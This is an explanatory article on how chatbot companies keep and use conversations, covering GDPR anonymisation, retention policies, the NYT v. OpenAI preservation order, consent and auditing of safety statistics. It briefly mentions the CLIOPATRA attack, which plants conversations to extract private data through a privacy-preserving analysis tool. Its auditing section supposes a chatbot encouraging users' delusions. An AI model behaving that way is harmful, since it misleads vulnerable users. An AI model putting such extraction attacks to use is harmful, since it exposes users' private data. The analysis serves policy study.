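But the longer a company keeps conversations, the more of them a breach can expose. A company that handles 100 million conversations a month holds about 100 million at any time if it deletes each after a month, and about six billion if it deletes each after five years. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with more than a million lines of records that included chat histories.

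Companies also find new uses for old conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training models on the chats of consumers who allowed it. The change covered new conversations and old ones that users reopened. A court can also order a company to hand over anything it still has.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires each company to justify its own retention periods under the law's principles, rather than setting a number of days.

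Under purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. The veterinary nurse gave Claude her letter to get it rewritten, not to help anyone study misuse. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company adds safeguards, which helps studies like Clio's. Whether routine product improvement counts as research is less clear. The company also needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use the data at all.

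Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. If staff can count job letters from two-sentence summaries, they will struggle to justify keeping the letters for that purpose. Storage limitation lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. Research can justify keeping the data longer, if there are safeguards.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if erasure would seriously impair research. Anyone the data describe has this right, so the island vet could ask the company to erase what the nurse wrote about his drinking. But he would first have to learn that the letter exists, and the company would have to find it without an account to search.

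### When does a conversation stop being personal data?

None of these rules apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, data are anonymous only if no one can be identified by any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Replacing a name with a code isn't enough if someone holds the key. In law, such data are pseudonymised, and they remain personal data for anyone who can link them back to people.

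The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The opinion doesn't cover conversation logs, but its reasoning applies to anything computed from them, so a file with no visible names can still fail the test if someone could recover the original text from it.

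In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the writers that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, found that this broke the rules, and the SRB challenged the finding in court.

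In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so a regulator needn't analyse its content or effects before treating it as that person's data. The court also accepted that pseudonymised data aren't always personal for everyone, since a recipient may be unable to identify the writers. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell the people who submitted comments who would receive them, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and the court judges it from the collector's point of view. The case involved a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

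Constantin applies the ruling to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily. OpenAI would still have to inform its users even if none of the contractors could work out who wrote a prompt.

Under this test, the raw log of the conversation about the nurse's letter is plainly personal data. It is linked to her account and contains her opinions, as well as details of the owner's drinking and his wife's cancer. The GDPR gives health information extra protection.

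Even with the names deleted, the letter is still personal data for a company that kept the original, because the company can match the two versions. The letter might count as anonymous for a research team abroad that has no access to the original and is forbidden by contract to look for the writer. If the team published it, islanders could recognise the owner, so the same text would be personal data again.

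In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained software to reconstruct text from embeddings, which look meaningless. The software recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 25 words each) exactly. Clio's summaries are not much longer, so their embeddings are probably no more anonymous than the summaries themselves.

The cluster title "Write job application letters" identifies nobody, but a title that mentioned the only veterinary practice on a small island would be personal data even if the cluster contained 400 conversations. Planted conversations are a harder case. Under Recital 26, the cost of identifying someone is a factor, so Anthropic's argument that the attack in *CLIOPATRA* isn't worth the effort carries some legal weight. That argument carries much less weight for a small firm that analyses all its conversations.

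Even when Clio's summaries are anonymous, Clio has to read personal data to write them, so that step must comply with the GDPR. The results of its safety runs are also personal data, because Anthropic can link them back to accounts. But a true statement that people in one valley ask about gambling debts may fall outside the GDPR because it doesn't identify any one person, even though it harms the group.

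This test may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. Under one of them, information would no longer be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this amendment, saying that it did not follow the court's case law and would significantly narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

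Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that a split in the EPP, the Parliament's largest group, had paused talks there. The existing definition remains in force.

### Laws that require records

Other laws set a minimum period. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets the same minimum for the companies that supply the system. Both minimums apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides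 otherwise.

This duty covers few ordinary chats. Suppose the nurse applies to an animal hospital that uses AI to rank applicants. The hospital would have to keep that system's logs because hiring is a high-risk use, but Claude doesn't become a high-risk system by helping her write the application. The logs the Act requires are also records of events, such as when the system ran and on what data, and needn't contain a whole conversation.

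The duty hasn't taken effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before then another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the law firm Garrigues, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

More important for chatbots, the same law lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, order a company to retain data. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the order can cover all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office's remit includes systems like ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, but the data would still stay on the company's servers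 for longer than users expect.

### What the companies keep

The table gives the rules for consumer accounts. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from terms Anthropic and Google published in 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Deleted, unless a person has reviewed it |
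| Chat the user lets the company train on | No fixed limit once de-identified and separated from the account | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |
| Chat flagged as breaking the rules | No fixed limit if needed for security | Up to 2 years, and 7 years for the classifier's scores | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |

Temporary chats don't vanish immediately either. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

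Keeping flagged conversations longest makes sense because they are few and the most likely to matter in an investigation, but most flags are false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags the nurse's résumé, Anthropic may keep it for two years even if she deletes it the same day, and may keep the classifier's score, which marks it as suspicious, for seven years.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also exempts from deletion any chat already de-identified and separated from the user's account. By then OpenAI may be unable to tell which copy was the nurse's. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to find someone's data, though she could help OpenAI find hers by quoting the letter. If the text still describes the island practice, it may well remain personal data, and she would have lost her practical means of deleting it.

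Businesses with sensitive material, such as hospitals and law firms, can ask for zero data retention. Classifiers can still block a request as it comes in, but the provider normally stores nothing afterwards, so staff have as little to investigate as with Meta's private chats. A criminal group with such an agreement would be the hardest to investigate, which is one reason companies approve customers individually.

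Zero-retention agreements usually have exceptions. Anthropic's documentation has allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and OpenAI can keep images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse. Ordinary business accounts have weaker protection. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, which tracks contract changes, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI had reserved the right to keep deleted business conversations beyond 30 days when reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. The customer may also store its own copy. If an animal hospital builds a chatbot on Claude and saves every conversation, a court could still order the hospital to produce them, even if Anthropic has promised to store nothing.

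### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained the models behind ChatGPT on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and the courts combined 16 of them. The newspapers wanted conversation logs as evidence of what ChatGPT produced, but users were deleting conversations every day.

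On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI confirmed it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that many users were angry when they found out. The order covered consumer accounts and most developers, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or developers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

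OpenAI objected that the order harmed its users' privacy, but in June District Judge Sidney Stein ruled that the company had to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360. The general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI went back to its usual deletion rules for new chats but still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

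The New York court order to keep deleted chats may have conflicted with Europeans' right to erasure. That right has an exception for legal duties, but only those under EU law or the national law of EU countries, so the order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, since it was defending itself in the case, but it would then have had to show that keeping so many people's deleted chats was necessary.

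The parties were also fighting over a different set of conversations. OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million conversations that took place between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Given those dates, the sample contained no conversations from the period when the preservation order was in force.

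OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million in de-identified form. She refused to reconsider on 2 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, in a ruling quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

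Wang included unrelated conversations because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires also counting the conversations in which it doesn't, a problem familiar to safety researchers. A party to a lawsuit also has good reason not to rely on a search designed by its opponent.

The judges relied on three protections. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the logs and how they could use them. A blog post, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, calls the last two protections nonsense, because researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to people. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches under code numbers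 instead of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches.

The comparison is only partly fair. AOL published its data and grouped each person's searches under one number, whereas OpenAI sampled separate conversations for a limited number of lawyers and experts. Even if OpenAI held only 10 billion conversations, the sample would contain one in 500, so most users would have few or none in it. But the critics are right about de-identification, because Zaman and Garimella's findings suggest that deleting identifiers leaves most of the personal information in place. The main protection for people in the sample is that its readers face punishment if they misuse it.

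The order to preserve deleted chats sets the more worrying precedent for safety research. One judge in an unrelated dispute can suspend a company's carefully designed retention policy for millions of people who aren't parties to the case and get no hearing.

### Police warrants

Police usually want a single person's conversations. In the United States, they generally need a warrant to get the content of messages from a provider, so they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get and can be enough for basic account details such as a name or payment record.

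Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported in October 2025 on what appeared to be the first known case of federal agents using a warrant to have OpenAI identify a user from prompts. Homeland Security agents in Maine were looking for the administrator of websites that shared child sexual abuse material. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated two harmless prompts, one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The agents requested details of the person who had entered them, and OpenAI handed over some data. The agents had apparently already identified their suspect from personal details mentioned in the undercover chats.

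Police used that warrant to find out who had typed two exact prompts, so it was likely to lead to only one person. A broader warrant could cover everyone who had asked how to poison a spouse, which would include novelists as well as anyone planning a murder. Google has received similar demands about searches. In a Denver arson case, police obtained details of accounts that had searched for the address of the burned house. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence in 2023, mainly because the officers had acted in good faith. A company that deletes logs after 30 days can answer such a demand for only the last 30 days.

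Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality people have with a lawyer or doctor. US courts haven't accepted one. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had written with Claude about his own case, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's terms gave him no reason to expect confidentiality. The FBI had found the documents when it searched his home, so a shorter retention period at Anthropic would not have kept them from the prosecutors.

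## Have users agreed to this?

The fraud defendant in Judge Rakoff's case lost his claim to confidentiality partly because of Anthropic's terms, which he may never have read. Companies also rely on their terms when they scan, study or train on conversations. But people use "consent" to mean accepting a company's terms, leaving a default setting alone, or making an informed choice. A company can learn what the veterinary nurse wants only from an informed choice.

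### Terms, defaults and choices

Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a person forms a contract by confirming that they accept the terms or just by using the service. Leaving a default setting on requires no action. To make an informed choice, though, the nurse would have to know what the company will do with her letter and be free to refuse without losing much.

Users accept safety monitoring when they accept the terms of service, and the main chatbot companies don't give consumers a setting that turns it off. Users usually accept research on aggregated data in the same way. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to aggregate or de-identify personal data and use it for research. OpenAI did, however, exclude people who had opted out of having their conversations used for training from its study of replayed conversations. The Clio paper describes exclusions for certain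 organisations but not for individual consumers.

Consumers can usually control only whether their conversations are used for model training. The table shows the first three chatbots' policies as of 2026. For Copilot and Meta AI, it relies on May 2025 policies reviewed in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study.

| Chatbot | Training on consumers' chats | Can the user refuse? |
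|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Yes |
| Claude | The user must choose, but the switch started in the "on" position | Yes, except for flagged chats and feedback |
| Gemini | On by default | Yes |
| Copilot (2025) | On by default | Yes |
| Meta AI (2025) | On by default | No clear way |

King and colleagues read 28 documents from six US companies and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon was thin, because its written policies didn't mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot. They also show how hard it is for users to make an informed choice. They had to read six OpenAI documents to learn what the company does with chats, and they found important facts in help pages that were missing from the main privacy policies. Business customers are usually excluded from training unless they opt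 in, while consumers have to look for a way to opt out.

The review covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders still don't know what data companies remove before training.

### Anthropic's pop-up

Before autumn 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in or its safety systems had flagged the conversation. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic announced that it would ask every consumer whether it could train on their chats. Existing users had to answer in a pop-up by 8 October (originally 28 September) to keep using Claude. Anyone who allowed training also accepted storage of their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

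The pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a training switch that was already on. According to a news report republished by TechYes, Anthropic would start training on the chats of people who clicked "Accept" straight away. Anthropic's change log describes this as training "if you choose to allow us to", whereas King and colleagues count it as an opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right, because Anthropic asked everyone but set the switch to on by default. heise online's *Opt-out required* points out that Anthropic had until then differed from competitors in not training on such chats.

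Anthropic gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one. It said the data would make its classifiers more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The false alarms about résumés suggest that the classifiers do need this improvement. But one switch covers both purposes, so the nurse can't let Anthropic use her résumé to improve the classifiers without also allowing its use in training Claude's coding skills.

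ThePrint reports that under the policy in force since July 2026, a user's refusal doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review. PPC Land adds that Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. So if Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags the nurse's résumé, her refusal no longer covers it.

### What do users know and expect?

Many users don't know there is a choice to make. Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert surveyed 3,270 British adults in 2024 and found that most regular chatbot users didn't know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, and some wrongly believed that health privacy law protected those conversations. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but someone who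 makes it hasn't given informed consent.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that most consider their chats sensitive. It also included an experiment that asked them how appropriate various ways of sharing chatbot data were. Informed consent and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, or whether it was used for research or advertising. With only 300 people, the experiment could have missed small effects, but it gives companies little reason to assume that users will accept a use of their chats because its purpose is good.

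None of this research directly measures whether people expect safety monitoring. A user who has seen ChatGPT refuse a request may guess that software checks messages, but may not guess that a person, such as a Project Lily contractor, could read the chat.

### When the law doesn't require consent

In Europe, a company often doesn't need consent to use personal data. The GDPR offers six legal grounds for doing so, and OpenAI relies on several of them. It uses its contract with the user to justify answering them, and legitimate interests to justify research, model training and most misuse monitoring, unless a specific law requires that monitoring. It asks for consent to personalise adverts. OpenAI would therefore ask the nurse before using her old chats to choose an advert, but it wouldn't ask before a classifier scored her letter.

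A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a test with three steps.

1. **The interest must be lawful, real and specific.** Safety monitoring passes easily. The GDPR's introduction names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and the European data protection regulators' Opinion 28/2024 gives the detection of fraudulent content or behaviour as an example.

2. **The use of the data must be necessary.** A company can't find dangerous messages without checking messages, so automatic scoring probably passes. Letting staff browse unflagged conversations probably doesn't, at least when a tool like Clio could answer the same question. Each improvement in privacy technology makes the more intrusive method harder to defend.

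3. **The user's interests must not outweigh the company's.** This depends on the harm, the safeguards and what users can reasonably expect. Software that scores the nurse's letter and keeps nothing does her little harm. If it flags the letter, a stranger may read it and the company may store it for years, so the company needs much better reasons and safeguards. The answer therefore depends mostly on what happens after a flag.

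Training is harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when a company collected so much data, particularly from children. But in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. A company has a weaker case for training on private chats than on public posts, because users haven't shown the chats to anyone else.

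Europeans can also object to any use based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. OpenAI lets users opt out of training without giving a reason. If a user objected to safety monitoring, a company would usually argue that protecting other people is a compelling reason, and it would probably win.

### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity and sexual life. To use such data, a company needs both an ordinary legal ground and a special exception. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have plainly made public themselves, and research or important public interests provided for in EU or national law. Legitimate interests isn't one of them.

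None of these fits safety monitoring well. A message to a chatbot isn't public. The nurse could give explicit consent for the use of her own medical history, but not for information about her employer's wife's cancer. A company can't avoid the problem by separating out the sensitive messages, because it would have to analyse all the messages to find the sensitive ones. In the Facebook case, the court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules.

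Companies' one respectable argument is that a classifier that looks for fraud doesn't use the wife's cancer as health information. The argument draws on advice from the European regulators in 2019 that a security camera's footage of someone in a wheelchair doesn't automatically count as health data, unless the operator analyses it to learn about people's health. But the court said in 2023 that the stricter rules apply whether or not the company was trying to learn anything sensitive. The analogy also fails for a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or psychosis, since its purpose is to learn about the user's health.

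OpenAI cites "vital interests", meaning the protection of someone's life, as its legal ground for alerting teenagers' parents. For health data, the vital interests exception applies only when the person is unable to consent. The company's European policy gives a legal ground for each purpose but doesn't name an exception for health data. The most sensitive safety work, looking for users in crisis, therefore has the weakest legal basis. A law that explicitly allowed such monitoring and set its limits would be better than relying on a company's reading of the exceptions.

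### The Italian case

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, tried to settle some of these questions. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and ten days later the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from using Italians' data. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts the conditions it set in April 2023 for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data and rely on either consent or legitimate interests instead. If it chose legitimate interests, it had to give users an easy way to object. OpenAI chose legitimate interests and created an opt-out form.

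In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Among other things, it found that OpenAI hadn't shown it had identified a legal ground for training before starting. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the unfinished case. The court didn't examine OpenAI's nine other objections, including the one about the legal ground for training.

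Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises the judgment. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Dublin base, which didn't exist when ChatGPT launched, so Ireland may be unable to punish what OpenAI did then, which would mean that no regulator can. In June 2026 PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. The fine is gone for now, but OpenAI's European users still have an opt-out.

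*Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) reports four Canadian privacy offices' findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The offices accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need, and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk because OpenAI had filtered out some personal details. Three offices still concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users wouldn't have expected this use. Quebec's office found that the setting allowing training on chats should have been off by default.

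Those findings concern training, not safety monitoring, and Canadian law relies more on consent than the GDPR does. They also concern a time when training on chats was new. Users may expect it by now, which raises the awkward possibility that a company could make a practice acceptable just by continuing it until people got used to it.

### Privacy as an appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, avoids this result. It holds that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A description of a flow must specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it passes. A doctor respects a patient's privacy when sending test results to a specialist, but would violate it by sending the same results to the patient's employer.

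On this view, asking whether the nurse consented to "use of her data" is too crude. Her letter might go to a classifier that keeps nothing, a safety reviewer, a contractor who rates replies, or a newspaper's lawyers, and each flow needs its own justification. Existing expectations are only a starting point. The further test is whether a flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the alternative and treats the people involved fairly, so a new flow can be acceptable even if it surprises people, and a familiar one can be wrong.

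Automatic checks for credible threats could pass this test, because few people would want an assistant that helps plan murders. Selling information about the nurse's job worries to advertisers would fail it, even if the practice became widely known.

The theory works less well when the setting is unclear. People use the same chat window as a secretary, a tutor and a therapist, sometimes within an hour, and each role has different rules. The survey of 300 ChatGPT users also fits the theory poorly, because under the theory the recipient and the purpose should have mattered, and apparently they didn't. Perhaps people haven't yet formed expectations specific to chatbots, so they default to expecting to be asked for permission.

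### Would abusers simply opt out?

Companies have a strong argument against making safety monitoring optional. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are abusing it. If 90% of the abusers and 20% of ordinary users opted out, the company could no longer monitor 900 of the abusers. It couldn't treat opting out as a warning sign either, because about two million ordinary users would also have opted out. Careless or impulsive abusers might leave the setting alone, but an organised operation like the dating studio would check it immediately.

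The argument justifies scoring everyone's messages, but it doesn't show that a company must keep harmless conversations, let people read them or train models on the ones it flags. Companies already run automatic checks without storing conversations for staff to investigate, both for businesses with zero data retention and for users of Meta's Incognito Chat. A company that offers this to a law firm can't claim that safety makes it impossible to offer to everyone else, although it can check a law firm's identity more easily than a consumer's.

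The argument is much weaker for research on totals. Someone who asks for help with a covering letter has no reason to avoid being counted. If 10% of users opted out and were twice as likely as the rest to discuss their health, a study would underestimate health conversations by about 9%, which is tolerable for most purposes. Opt-outs would distort counts of deliberate misuse far more, but a company could take those counts from its compulsory safety checks.

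The nurse may object to a study's purpose even if its totals are well protected and reveal almost nothing about any one person. She might be glad to help measure wrongful refusals but unwilling to help a company study its market. Companies should let her opt out of the totals, since the research would lose little.

### People who were never asked

The nurse cannot use her account settings to consent on behalf of the island vet or his wife. Anthropic's 2026 terms, as PPC Land reports them, make users responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions for whatever they enter. But the nurse could hardly ask her employer's permission to describe his drinking, so the clause does not protect him.

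The GDPR generally doesn't apply to individuals writing for private purposes, but it does apply to the company. A company that gets people's data from someone else must normally inform them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Here it would first have to work out who the vet was, which would invade his privacy further. The company protects him better by counting his interests in the balancing test and having its software leave him out of summaries. OpenAI also lets users upload their phone's address book, which includes people who don't use its services, and tells the user if any of them later joins.

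Children can agree to very little on their own. King and colleagues found in 2025 that four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in. Microsoft didn't use teenagers' chats, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18. But a company has to know a user's age to apply such rules, and finding out requires more personal data. Anthropic may now ask for an identity document or an image of the user's face. In 2023 OpenAI told the Garante it would use a firm whose software estimates age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years, which is too imprecise to tell a 17-year-old from an adult.

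If the practice gave the nurse a ChatGPT business account, OpenAI wouldn't normally train on her chats, but the account's administrators could read them. At a small practice, the administrator may well be the owner, who must not see the letter. European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because employees can face consequences for refusing their employer.

### Asking people to donate their conversations

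Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by asking people to donate old conversations, as Karnam and colleagues did with their paid volunteers. Donating a conversation is much closer to an informed choice than accepting a clause in the terms. The donors also wrote without researchers in mind, unlike WildChat's users.

A sample of donated chats is biased because donors differ from other users. Suppose that 10% of users have written to a chatbot about suicide, and that they are only a third as likely to donate as other users. Then only 3.6% of donors will have done so, and the study will underestimate the rate by almost two-thirds. Researchers often correct a sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older people, but that doesn't help here because donors differ in what the researchers want to measure. Payment attracts people who need the money, donors may delete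 embarrassing chats first, and scammers won't volunteer. Donated chats also describe relatives and colleagues who haven't agreed to share anything.

Donated conversations are a poor way to find out how common a harm is, but they are useful for checking the tools that measure it. Researchers can run a classifier on them, read the conversations it flags, and ask the donors what they meant.

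## How can regulators and outside researchers check what a company reports?

Donated conversations can show how well a classifier works on the donors' chats, but not whether a company has described other users' chats correctly. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher, as saying of the companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Protecting users' privacy makes the reports harder to check, because an auditor has little left to test a claim against if a company deletes its logs, publishes only totals and adds noise to them.

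### Checking one number

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot encouraged a user's delusion in 0.1% of conversations. It sampled a million conversations, and its classifier flagged 1,000. An outsider would have to check the definition of encouraging a delusion, the sample, the classifier and the count.

| Part of the claim | What an outsider needs | Raw conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The classifier's instructions, with examples of borderline cases | No, invented examples will do |
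| Sample | The sampling rules, the number of conversations excluded at each step, and a list of conversation codes with dates and account types | No |
| Classifier | Conversations it flagged and conversations it passed, for people to judge again | Yes |
| Count | The classifier's verdict for each conversation code | No |

The definition matters because many cases are borderline. If the chatbot wrongly convinces the veterinary nurse that no other practice would hire her, the company has to decide whether that is a delusion or just bad advice.

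An unrepresentative sample can distort the result even if no one lies. If the company left out a fifth of its traffic, and delusions were three times as common in that fifth, the true rate would be 0.14%. Facebook mistakenly gave researchers data that covered only about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the error in 2021 by comparing totals from the data with those in a report the company had published, without reading anyone's posts.

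The classifier is the hard part. If r is the reported share, s is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, the true share is

(r − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a chatbot encourages delusions in 0.2% of conversations, a classifier that finds half of those cases and raises no false alarms would produce a reported rate of 0.1%. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce the same rate even if the chatbot had never encouraged a delusion.

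To measure s and f, people have to read real conversations. An auditor could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points by reading 400 of the 1,000 flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find, because they are among the 999,000 conversations that the classifier passed. If one in every 1,000 of these were a missed case, the auditor would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 cases, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. Nearly all of the 100,000 would be harmless conversations like the nurse's. The auditor could read fewer by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged, but would then overlook cases that it came nowhere near flagging.

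Deletion is the biggest obstacle to such an audit. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days and publishes its report after 60, nobody, including the company, can recheck the classifier on that sample. Noise added for privacy matters less because it would barely change a count of 1,000, though every recount by an outside team would use more of the privacy budget.

Academic researchers also have to choose between protecting privacy and keeping the data others need to check their work. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their volunteers' ChatGPT histories within three years of finishing the project, after which nobody will be able to recheck their figures.

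### What must companies hand over?

Four recent laws require AI companies to report on harm or on how they handle it. The table shows what each one asks for.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Totals | Details of cases | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | Only patterns connected to an incident | Yes, including the inputs that led to the harm | Not routinely |
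| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | A short statement | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with reports due from July 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | A short statement | No |

The EU's AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents, which the European Commission (2025) distinguishes in draft guidance. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, access to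 a model or a recall until 2 August 2026.

A company can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, commits companies to monitoring their models after release. It lists "privacy-preserving logging" as one possible method, along with collecting users' feedback, watching public forums and supporting outside research. It doesn't specify how private the logging must be or how long companies should keep the logs.

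The chapter is much more specific about serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must describe the chain of events, the model's inputs and outputs, and any related pattern its monitoring found, such as near misses. Parts of a user's conversation could therefore reach the AI Office, though the company must redact anything that other EU laws protect. The company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

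The chapter also explains why a company should start collecting this information before anything goes wrong. By the time it learns of an incident, the evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". That is a good reason to keep records, but keeping them conflicts directly with deleting conversations early.

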